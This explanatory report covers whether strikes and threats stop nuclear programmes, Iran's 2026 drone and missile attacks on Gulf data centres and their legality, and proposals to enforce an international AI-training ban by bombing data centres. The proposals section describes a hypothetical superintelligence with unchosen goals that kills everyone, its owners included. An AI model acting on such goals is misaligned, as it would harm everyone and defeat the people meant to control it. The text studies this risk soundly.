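*Attacking the Atom* examines whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. A strike can cause delay directly, by destroying equipment that takes time to replace. It can also scare off foreign suppliers, as when France refused to rebuild Osirak. The study found that peacetime strikes caused modest delays and that wartime strikes were less effective.

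Wartime attackers often needed several attempts. Germany's nuclear programme needed heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. The Allies believed this supply was the programme's main bottleneck, but they took most of two years to cut it off. British commandos tried and failed to destroy the plant in 1942. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it in November 1943 and set back production by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship their heavy water and equipment out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

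The contrast between wartime and peacetime strikes is probably weaker evidence about the effects of war than it seems. A government planning a single raid in peacetime can wait for a good target and good intelligence. Some wartime raids also had aims other than nonproliferation. Iraq, for example, bombed Iran's power reactors at Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against economic targets. There is also little evidence from peacetime. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, on Osirak and Al Kibar, and scholars still disagree about what the Osirak strike achieved.

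Both raids hit a programme that depended on foreign help and on a single site, whose location Israel knew. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that a strike on Iran was unlikely to work because Iran had many sites, possibly including secret ones, and enough experts to rebuild without much outside help. They were right about the hidden sites, as the inspectors' ignorance of the newest plant at Isfahan shows. But they expected Iran to rebuild fairly quickly, and 17 months after the first bombing no one had publicly identified a working enrichment plant there.

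Early strikes have the best record of delaying a programme but are also the hardest to justify. *Attacking the Atom* points out that when the target is still far from a bomb, an attacker has the weakest justification under international law and other governments are most likely to object. An attacker that waits until it can prove the danger will usually face more sites and more trained people, and have less to gain from bombing.

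### How often military threats succeed

Threats are more common than raids on nuclear plants. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. It includes threats that look like bluffs in hindsight, because the target could not be sure at the time. It excludes threats between enemies already at war and demands that nobody stated openly, so Israel's raids on the two reactors fall outside the data.

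Success here means that the target complied with the main part of the demand. It excludes cases where the threatening state later took what it wanted by force, as the United States and its allies did when they expelled Iraq from Kuwait.

| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Threatener spends more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatener spends less | 47 | 59.6% |
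| Nuclear-armed threatener, target without nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other pairings | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatener mobilises troops or stages manoeuvres | 162 | 50.0% |
| No such show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Surprisingly, stronger states did worse. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, explains this by reputation. A target that gives in once looks like a state that will give in again, so it loses more by complying than the thing demanded. The threatener can compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that military strength makes it more likely to underestimate this loss and so offer too little. His example is the Soviet Union's dealings with Finland in 1939. His argument is compatible with Pauly's view that targets find it hard to trust a strong state's promise of restraint, and both accounts imply that a threatener should improve its offer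 rather than increase its threat.

*Unfair fights* (Schub 2017) finds that when a shift in power is coming, a larger initial gap between the two sides makes preventive conflict more likely. Together with Sechser's figures, this suggests that very strong states fail more often when they make threats and attack more readily when they fear a rival's rise. One plausible reason is that a state that can attack with little loss to itself has less need to make a deal.

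The figures on shows of force are limited evidence that mobilising makes a threat more convincing, because they are simple comparisons and governments probably mobilise for the demands they care about most. Most of the demands (123 of the 210 episodes) also concerned territory, not weapons programmes. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every threat and military mobilisation that American presidents have used to compel other states since 1970. Its results call into question the standard theories about costly signals, reputation and assurances, which is a reason to be less confident in Sechser's 50 per cent and in Pauly's pattern.

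### Cases that never enter the data

All of these counts miss threats so convincing that a government never starts a weapons programme, because such threats leave no crisis for a scholar to record. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019), a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Fuhrmann compares the problem to judging a speed limit, which requires looking at the drivers who slow down as well as the ones who get tickets.

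Counting only the punished programmes can greatly understate how often a policy of punishment succeeds. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and fear of punishment stops 14 of them before they begin. The other six go ahead and are punished, which stops one of them. Counting only those six gives a success rate of 17 per cent, although the policy stopped 15 of the 20 governments, or 75 per cent.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University found that American sanctions stopped nuclear weapons programmes already under way in only three of 22 cases. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), which uses a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, he argues that sanctions worked mainly by deterring countries from starting programmes. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. After that, countries that relied on the United States for trade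 and protection mostly did not start programmes. Those that did were isolated governments with little to lose, so sanctions had little effect on them. Miller reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple afterwards.

The exceptions support his argument. South Korea and Taiwan had begun their programmes before the new laws, so they had not expected punishment, and they stopped under US pressure. Iraq backed down, and Iran did for a time, after sanctions proved more costly than either had foreseen.

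But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also came into force in 1970, and suppliers of nuclear equipment began to coordinate their export rules a few years later. Miller controlled for treaty membership and found much the same pattern. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty's existence may have changed the behaviour of members and non-members alike, which would be hard to separate from the effect of the American laws.

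Miller's result does not apply directly to bombing. Sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States, such as South Korea, which the United States had no need to threaten with air raids. A threat of force has to work on enemies, who have much less to lose from a break with the United States. Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak might also have contributed to the fall in new programmes, since most of the fall came after that year. But if fear of Israeli aircraft were the main cause, the countries showing restraint should mostly be Israel's enemies. Miller finds instead that restraint goes with dependence on the United States.

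The record probably makes strikes look more effective than they are, whereas it makes threats look less effective. Governments tend to bomb the programmes that look easiest to bomb. Israel hit two single reactors before either had started up. American officials turned down raids on China, where they did not know which plants mattered, and on North Korea, which could shell Seoul. The strikes that took place therefore probably caused longer delays, on average, than strikes would have caused in the cases where leaders decided against them.

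Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of the debate over nuclear threats neglect selection effects. A state that defies a nuclear power has usually already taken its weapons into account, so reminding it of them changes little. Threats should work better when the target did not take those weapons into account before entering the dispute. An earlier draft, Downes and Glaser (2024), put the success rate at 30 per cent.

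### The cases side by side

The table below covers the main cases from the earlier sections. The entries on retaliation and intelligence are rough judgements about the situation at the time.

| Case | Threat to the target | Could it retaliate? | One key site? | Intelligence | Assurance | Effect on the programme | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | None | Yes, against Taiwan | No | Poor | None | Tested a bomb in 1964 | None |
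| China, 1969 | Soviet hints | Yes | No | Unclear | Not trusted | Tests continued | None |
| Iraq, 1981 | None | Little | Yes | Good on the site | None | Reactor destroyed; secret effort grew | Continued but missed the secret work |
| Libya, 1990 | Hinted | Little | Yes | Fair | None | Fire, probably staged | None |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Yes, and strikes | Little | No | Poor before inspections | Promised, then undercut | Nearly all banned weapons destroyed | Obstructed access, then none |
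| North Korea, 1994 | No ultimatum | Yes, against Seoul | Partly | Good on buildings, poor on plutonium | Yes | Plutonium frozen for eight years | Inspectors stayed until 2002 |
| Libya, 1996 | Yes | Little | Yes | Fair | None | Work suspended | None |
| Sudan, 1998 | None | Little | Yes | Weak | None | No weapons work proved at the site | US opposed an inquiry |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Yes | Little | No | Wrong | None it believed | No stockpiles left to remove | Access until the invasion |
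| Libya, 2003 | Implied | Little | No | Good | Yes | Nuclear programme ended; some chemicals hidden | Access granted |
| Syria, 2007 | None | Yes | Yes | Good on the reactor | None | Reactor destroyed; no known rebuilding | One visit |
| Syria, 2013 | Yes | Little | No | Incomplete | Yes | Declared stock removed; some weapons kept | Access, with deception |
| Iran, 2012–15 | Yes | Yes | No | Good at declared plants | Yes | Strict limits | Much wider access |
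| Iran, 2025–26 | Yes, and strikes | Yes | No | Good on plants, poor on uranium | Not trusted | Known enrichment stopped; uranium unaccounted for | None at bombed plants |

The clearest pattern is that no strike in the table led to lasting access for inspectors. Iraq shut them out after the 1998 bombing, and Iran did so after the 2025 strikes. Syria let them into Al Kibar once, after the ruins were gone. The best result of a strike was Iraq's agreement in January 1993 to let UN aircraft fly. Inspectors worked for years only where the target had accepted terms, as in Iraq after 1991, North Korea, Libya after 2003, and Iran after 2015.

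Successful cases also tend to include assurances, but largely because every deal contains promises. Better evidence comes from promises made before the target agreed, such as the American hint in March 2013 that Iran could keep some enrichment. Iraq in 2002 is an exception, since Saddam let inspectors in without trusting any promise. Miller (2019) recommends keeping promises to the target by making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and by putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes instead of demanding changes on many issues before granting any relief.

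The ability to retaliate did not reliably prevent attack. China, North Korea, Syria and Iran all had it, but Syria and Iran were still attacked. Poor intelligence did not always prevent attack either. It troubled American planners in 1964, but the United States later struck Sudan and invaded Iraq on evidence that was weak or wrong. Israel destroyed the only reactor that mattered in both Iraq and Syria, whereas the bombing of many Iranian sites left the enriched uranium unaccounted for. Programmes that depend on a single site are plausibly easier to destroy, but three cases are too few to establish a rule.

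### What other states learn from a strike

A strike may matter more for its effect on other governments than on its target. Days after the American bombing of Iran in June 2025, the strategist Matthew Kroenig argued in The Washington Post that leaders everywhere would now hesitate to seek nuclear weapons. According to The Hill's *Trump’s bombs won’t solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, he suggested that the United States "declare a new foreign policy doctrine of counter-proliferation through military force".

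William Becker, who wrote the article in The Hill, replied that early reports suggested the bombs had not destroyed the buried plant. He added that Iran had attacked an American base in response, and that a surprise raid gets harder once everyone expects it. Becker's first point was weaker by late 2026, when known enrichment had stopped. Earlier cases support his last point. After attacks or threats, Iraq hid its enrichment work, and Libya and Iran built inside mountains.

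Aaron Holland accepts much of Kroenig's case. In Global Security Review's *How US and Israeli Attacks on Iran Will Reshape the Future*, he argues that a state hostile to the United States must now be able to survive an attack before it can hope to finish a bomb. That requires deep tunnels, air defences, spare facilities and great secrecy, which most countries cannot afford, so he expects fewer states to try. But he warns that those that do may rush, hide everything and skip the slow steps that give outsiders time to react. This is Miller's selection effect, with force in place of sanctions. The threat deters less determined states and leaves the programmes that are hardest to find and stop.

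Whether a strike deters a watching government depends on how it changes that government's beliefs about how likely it is to be struck itself and how much its programme is worth. In the earlier example, the programme is worth 10 and a strike would mean a loss of 30, so the government stops if it thinks a strike is at least 25 per cent likely. Suppose it put the chance at 20 per cent before seeing Iran bombed and 35 per cent afterwards. It should now stop. But if the same events persuade it that only nuclear weapons bring safety, and the programme's value to it doubles to 20, the threshold rises to 40 per cent and it carries on. That belief is easy to hold because North Korea has nuclear weapons and nobody has bombed it.

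Kroenig's claim about leaders around the world is also too broad. Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear plants in the early 1950s. An American ally considering a bomb today has little reason to fear an air raid, and Holland leaves open how Washington would respond to such an ally. The prospect of losing American support probably matters more to that country than what happened at Fordow.

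Some governments learned from the Osirak raid that they could bomb nuclear plants too. Libya wanted to hit Dimona in return and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither showed much interest. India made plans to attack Pakistan's nuclear plants within a year or so of the raid. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, but they landed nowhere near it.

The events of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to settle the argument. A government will not announce that it has quietly dropped its plans, and it will try to hide a secret programme for as long as it can. Iraq and Iran each hid enrichment work for years before outsiders learned of it.

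## Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran retaliated against American bases and civilian businesses in the Gulf. Its targets included data centres, which house networked computers that store data and run software for banks, governments and AI companies. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

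### From drones to cruise missiles

Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power and storage. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. AWS said a drone had landed nearby, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), whereas RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site. The Intercept dates the first strikes to three days after the war began, which can't be right, because Amazon confirmed the damage on 2 March.

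The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Banking, payment and food-delivery apps stopped working in the UAE. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank attributed its app's outage to a regional IT disruption, without mentioning AWS.

AWS divides each region into separate sites called availability zones, so customers who spread their work across zones can keep running if one fails. This protects them well against a fire or a power cut in one place. But the attacks damaged several sites at once, and the usual redundancy failed, as Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

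On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Iran's Bank Sepah. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, by Emily Harding of the Washington think tank CSIS, doesn't name the attacker. She writes that the site held salary data for Iran's army and its Revolutionary Guard, and that the strike disrupted their pay. The same day, a news outlet tied to the Guard listed 29 "tech targets" belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE.

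Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again later in March, according to W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center* (2026) reported that on 1 April Iranian missiles struck the Bahraini headquarters of Batelco, a telecoms company that hosts AWS equipment there. The next day the Guard said it had also hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's government denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*, but Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* treats the damage as fact.

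The Modern War Institute article also says that Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets after the Oracle strike. But Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that the Guard threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple the day before the Bahrain strike. The order matters because a list issued after a strike can justify that strike or threaten the next one, but can't be used to coerce anyone beforehand.

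On 21 July the Guard claimed that its cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) noted that Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not yet responded. Bloomberg later found damage at two sites in independent satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The images support the claim that Iran hit the sites but don't necessarily show that they were destroyed.

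### Recovery and permanent losses

Some customers recovered quickly. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its services to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. But on 30 April AWS said repairs to the data centres would take several months and that it had suspended billing in the meantime. It had already waived its March charges in the two regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*.

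On 15 September AWS announced that some of the data was permanently lost. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that AWS could not recover anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones. Most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

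The UAE is better evidence than Bahrain of what a few cheap drones can do. The reported strikes on AWS in the UAE date from 1 March, and more than six months later the company still could not say when it would restore service. In Bahrain, Iran had also fired missiles at sites by the time AWS gave up on the data, so the losses there don't show what drones alone can do.

### What Iran wanted

Iranian state television said the Guard had attacked the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Later statements were closer to ordinary coercion. In April the Guard said it had warned that it would act if assassinations of Iranians continued, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the Guard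 described the Bahrain strike as its first action against "espionage" firms. The Guard said the July attack was in response to an American strike the day before on Darkhovin, an Iranian nuclear power station under construction.

Iran was therefore punishing its enemies and trying to make them stop attacking, which Schelling calls compellence. But the damage fell on Amazon, its customers and two Gulf states, which could not call off Israeli assassinations or American air raids and could at best complain to Washington. A truce followed within a week of the April strikes, but by then Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, which gave the United States a much stronger reason to stop fighting.

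Iran's strikes show that an attacker can put a large commercial data centre out of action for months. A data centre is a big building at a fixed address, and it depends on outside power, water and data lines. The strikes provide little evidence about whether a threat would make a government or company stop training an advanced model, because Iran did not ask anyone to limit AI.

An attack on data centres might disrupt AI training more than the Gulf strikes disrupted cloud services. Careem could move overnight because ordinary cloud services can run in many places, whereas training a leading model can require more than 100,000 specialised chips working together, and few companies have a spare cluster of that size. But a government trying to stop AI development would have to hit far more than a handful of sites in small states. The world has over 10,000 data centres, and most American and Chinese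 ones are on home soil, where an attack would risk war with a nuclear power. Amazon kept building, and it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict regulates how states fight, and it applies equally to both sides, whoever had the right to go to war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out the main rules on targeting. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but customary international law binds them to the same basic rules.

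The first rule is distinction, which allows attacks only on military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, applies the standard two-part test for a military objective. The object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part of the test is civilian.

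Whether a data centre is a legitimate target usually depends on how armed forces use it now or plan to use it. Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon doesn't make every Amazon building a target. A site that processes military intelligence would qualify, but one that held only park rangers' personnel files would not.

The Bank Sepah site is harder to classify. An army needs to pay its soldiers, but payroll supports the fighting only indirectly. The Pentagon's law of war manual says that an object's contribution need not be direct or proximate. A study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether a payroll server is a military objective.

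Just Security argues that a data centre is not a lawful target merely because it trained a model that the military later adopted. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a data centre now training a model for use in military operations could be one. By the same reasoning, a data centre training a very powerful civilian model would not become a military objective just because another government feared the result.

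Nobody has shown publicly that any armed force was using the Gulf sites. The United States generally requires cloud contractors to keep government data in the country or on US bases, which makes such use less likely. But armed forces want computing close to the fighting, because distance adds delay. An attacker unsure whether a building is civilian should presume that it is, and must settle the question before attacking. Taken literally, the explanation on Iranian television describes an unlawful attack, because Iran could not lawfully bomb the sites to find out what they did. If the sites had no military use and were not about to get one, the strikes were unlawful whatever Iran expected to gain.

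### Buildings that serve banks and armies at once

Suppose an air force rents one hall of a data centre and banks rent the other nine. Even if the air force's hall makes the building a military objective, the attacker must respect proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

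The result depends on whether the attacker counts damage to the nine civilian halls. The United States and Israel treat a building like this as one military objective, so damage to the banks' servers inside it doesn't count. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that it does count, so the attacker must weigh the damage to nine halls of civilian equipment against the military advantage. That advantage may be small, since the air force probably keeps copies of its data elsewhere.

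Harm outside the building is harder still to assess. Inconvenience, such as being unable to open a banking app, does not count, while patients' deaths after a hospital loses a critical service do count if the attacker could have foreseen them. But outsiders rarely know what a data centre hosts, and León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that the cloud is often opaque even to the companies that run it. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is itself an object. If it isn't, the calculation would include the wrecked machines but might not include the records that AWS lost permanently.

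An attacker must also take feasible precautions. In the ICRC's view, that could mean using a cyber operation to cut off the air force's access, or hitting only the hall the air force uses if a weapon could do that without starting a fire in the rest of the data centre. Governments on the defending side also have a duty to keep military work away from civilian servers where feasible. South Korea has a separate data centre for its armed forces, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Microsoft and Amazon offer cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon, but Google says the Pentagon also uses its general public cloud.

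Nuclear power stations have stronger legal protection than data centres. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on them, even when they are military objectives, if an attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The protection ends only if a station's electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The article also covers dams and dykes, but not data centres, because its purpose is to prevent floods and radioactive releases. An unfinished station with no fuel, as Darkhovin apparently was, would probably not be covered either.

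### Defence, siting and insurance since the strikes

Data-centre companies plan for hackers and natural disasters, but not for missiles. UNIDIR points out that the largest sites are the size of small cities, which makes them hard to hide and extremely expensive to defend. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (June 2026) found that no US federal agency was responsible for leading a national response to an attack on data centres.

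Harding proposed that Washington treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, but not specify which companies it considers critical. This policy might deter a country at peace with the United States, but it would probably have done little to deter Iran, because the United States was already bombing Iran when the first drones hit Amazon's data centres. She also wants the government to share more intelligence with these companies and to consider acting as a backup insurer if commercial policies don't cover acts of war.

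Some investors have become more cautious about the Gulf. Pure Data Centre Group paused its planned investments in the Middle East. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the UAE but had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may not be the only reason for the delay. The UAE is considering putting data centres underground, as Iran did with its enrichment plant at Fordow, although underground data centres would still need power and cooling from outside.

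Other companies are still building in the region. The Modern War Institute reports that cheap energy continues to draw investment to Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have committed to projects of several gigawatts. It also describes American plans for single campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts. These campuses would be much further from Iranian drones but would put far more computing power in one place than any site Iran hit.

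## Proposals for an AI treaty enforced by strikes on data centres

In an essay published by TIME on 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed bombing data centres to stop the training of dangerous AI. The essay appeared three years before Iranian drones hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf. Yudkowsky was an American writer and decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky had not signed it because he thought it asked for too little.

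### The 2023 essay

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down large clusters of AI chips and track every AI chip sold. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of such an exchange.

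Vice covered that passage under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and other readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes. On 31 March he replied that he had not suggested this and still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that treaty members should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. Vice's headline roughly matches the essay's order of priorities, but the essay does not call for a nuclear attack.

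Yudkowsky also argued that members should announce all this in advance. If a nuclear-armed outsider wrongly believed it could scare them out of striking, the misunderstanding could start a war. That risk would exist even if the members were wrong about the danger of AI.

He answered critics who accused him of advocating violence by saying that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force differs from unlawful force. His defence therefore depends partly on whether the strikes would be lawful. He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal.

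### Why one cluster might endanger everyone

The proposal rests on the premise that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger everyone wherever it was built. A modern AI model's behaviour is produced by an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, rather than written by hand. Nobody can reliably read the model's goals from those numbers or set those goals directly. A superintelligence with goals that nobody chose might kill everyone, including its owners, to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of what it was doing.

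If the proposals are right that superintelligence could kill everyone, even one country outside the agreement is too many. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea building nuclear weapons, but the first failure of an agreement on superintelligence might end the agreement and kill everyone.

Yudkowsky thought extinction was the most likely result. His colleagues at MIRI argue that even a 10 per cent chance would justify stopping. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least that chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

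Someone who accepts a 10 per cent chance that AI in general will cause a catastrophe need not accept the same figure for a particular cluster. A government deciding whether to bomb one data centre has to compare the chance that this data centre will cause a catastrophe, which may be tiny, with the chance that bombing it will start a war. MIRI argues that nobody can predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities, so the limit has to be low and apply to all of them. This is a good argument for a cautious limit, but a weaker one for risking nuclear war over every cluster that exceeds it.

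### The draft agreement of 2025

In November 2025 MIRI published a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others and would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the monitoring. The halt on developing superintelligence could last for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

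The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and sets these limits:

| Training run | What members must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report it beforehand and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibit it |
| Above 10²³, if it further trains an existing model | Prohibit it |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that companies had already completed. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable.

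Outsiders cannot easily count the operations a cluster performs, so the draft also controls chips. Within 120 days, members would have to place any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Running efficiently, a legal, unmonitored cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

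A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), and the member would have to open the site within 24 hours. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could delay a comparable visit for up to 24 days. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

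Because the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having each of them run an independent verification effort, using its own intelligence agencies and everything the technical body learns.

### Article XII

Article XII of the draft allows a member to take "Protective Actions" when it has "credible evidence" that any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the main articles or imminently intends to. The draft does not define "credible". But under Article II, members must assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. An accuser would therefore have to show that a large, unapproved training run was taking place, but not what it was for.

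This presumption avoids the problem of proving intent, which arose over the factories at Rabta and Al-Shifa, by treating innocent and dangerous projects alike. The technical body can approve exceptions for work such as medical AI, but a hospital group that trained a large model without asking for approval would count as pursuing superintelligence.

Members should normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or use military force to disable or destroy them. In emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", they may skip the milder steps.

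The article also limits what an attacker may do:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical".
- The attacker may not use it to take territory or resources, or to change the government.
- The attacker must publish a statement that names the activities and assets it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop.
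- The action must end when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or when the attacker decides the threat is over.

These limits make the assurance more explicit than it was in most of the historical cases. Saddam Hussein, for example, had no promise that Washington would leave him in power if he disarmed. The draft is weaker on who decides to use force, because members can strike without permission and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. If that review needs consensus, as the Council's other decisions do, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Resolution 1441 left a similar gap over who could decide to use force against Iraq.

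Another difficulty is that members must submit lists of their computing sites every 90 days, and a government might fear that it was handing over a list of targets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering chips into known places would make them easier to disable. India and Pakistan also exchange the coordinates of their nuclear installations, but under a treaty that forbids attacking them. Article XII implies that a monitored site is safe if it obeys the rules, but members do not explicitly promise not to attack it. Adding that promise would have few drawbacks and might reassure such a government.

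The draft cites several precedents for Protective Actions: the UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and Operation Desert Fox against Iraq in 1998. These show that states take such measures, but the results are less encouraging, since both bombing campaigns ended with inspectors shut out. None of the measures took place under a treaty that allowed one member to attack another country on its own judgement.

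### A hidden cluster outside the agreement

Before the treaty takes effect, a small, rich country that never joins could buy 2,000 H100 chips and install them in an ordinary industrial building.

The coalition would first try to cut off the project's supply of chips. Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to non-members. This could be effective because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Norland's existing chips would gradually wear out. MIRI also wants to offer countries like Norland technical help and access to the coalition's computers. If Norland joined, it could keep its chips, subject to supervision.

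Suppose Norland refuses. Members would have to find its cluster, which would draw roughly 2 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000, so Norland's might well escape notice. Suppose a Norland engineer then flees abroad, where the agreement offers whistleblowers asylum, and reports that Norland is training a large general-purpose model. The engineer may be telling the truth, as Hussein Kamil largely did about Iraq's weapons, or exaggerating, as Khidhir Hamza apparently did.

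The deadlines for answering complaints and admitting inspectors would not help, because Norland never accepted them. The Council could ask Norland for information, but Norland might reply that it was designing medicines, and nobody could refute that by looking at the chips. Norland could support its claim by letting inspectors examine its code and data, but it would have to trust them with its commercial and military secrets.

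Meanwhile, Norland's cluster would continue training and, at the speed assumed for the 16-chip limit, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about six days. Sanctions take months or years to work, so a member could call almost any case time-sensitive and go straight to sabotage or bombing.

But exceeding the limit would not make the model dangerous. The same cluster would need about two months to reach 10²⁵ operations and 19 months to reach 10²⁶. Around 30 models had already exceeded 10²⁵ by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the draft. Unless Norland had found much better training methods, the coalition would have time to try sanctions. The draft would be safer if the emergency exception depended on how soon a project could produce something dangerous rather than how soon it could break the limit.

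If a member bombed the building anyway, it would have to publish its reasons. The treaty would bar the other members, but not Norland, from retaliating.

A visible failure to stop Norland could also break up the coalition. MIRI warns that members with their own chips might leave the agreement and join the race if they doubted that anyone could stop an outsider's project. The threat of force is therefore meant to reassure members as well as deter outsiders. The need to reassure members gives the coalition a strong reason to act on the engineer's story even if it is unsure of the facts.

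### What the UN Charter allows

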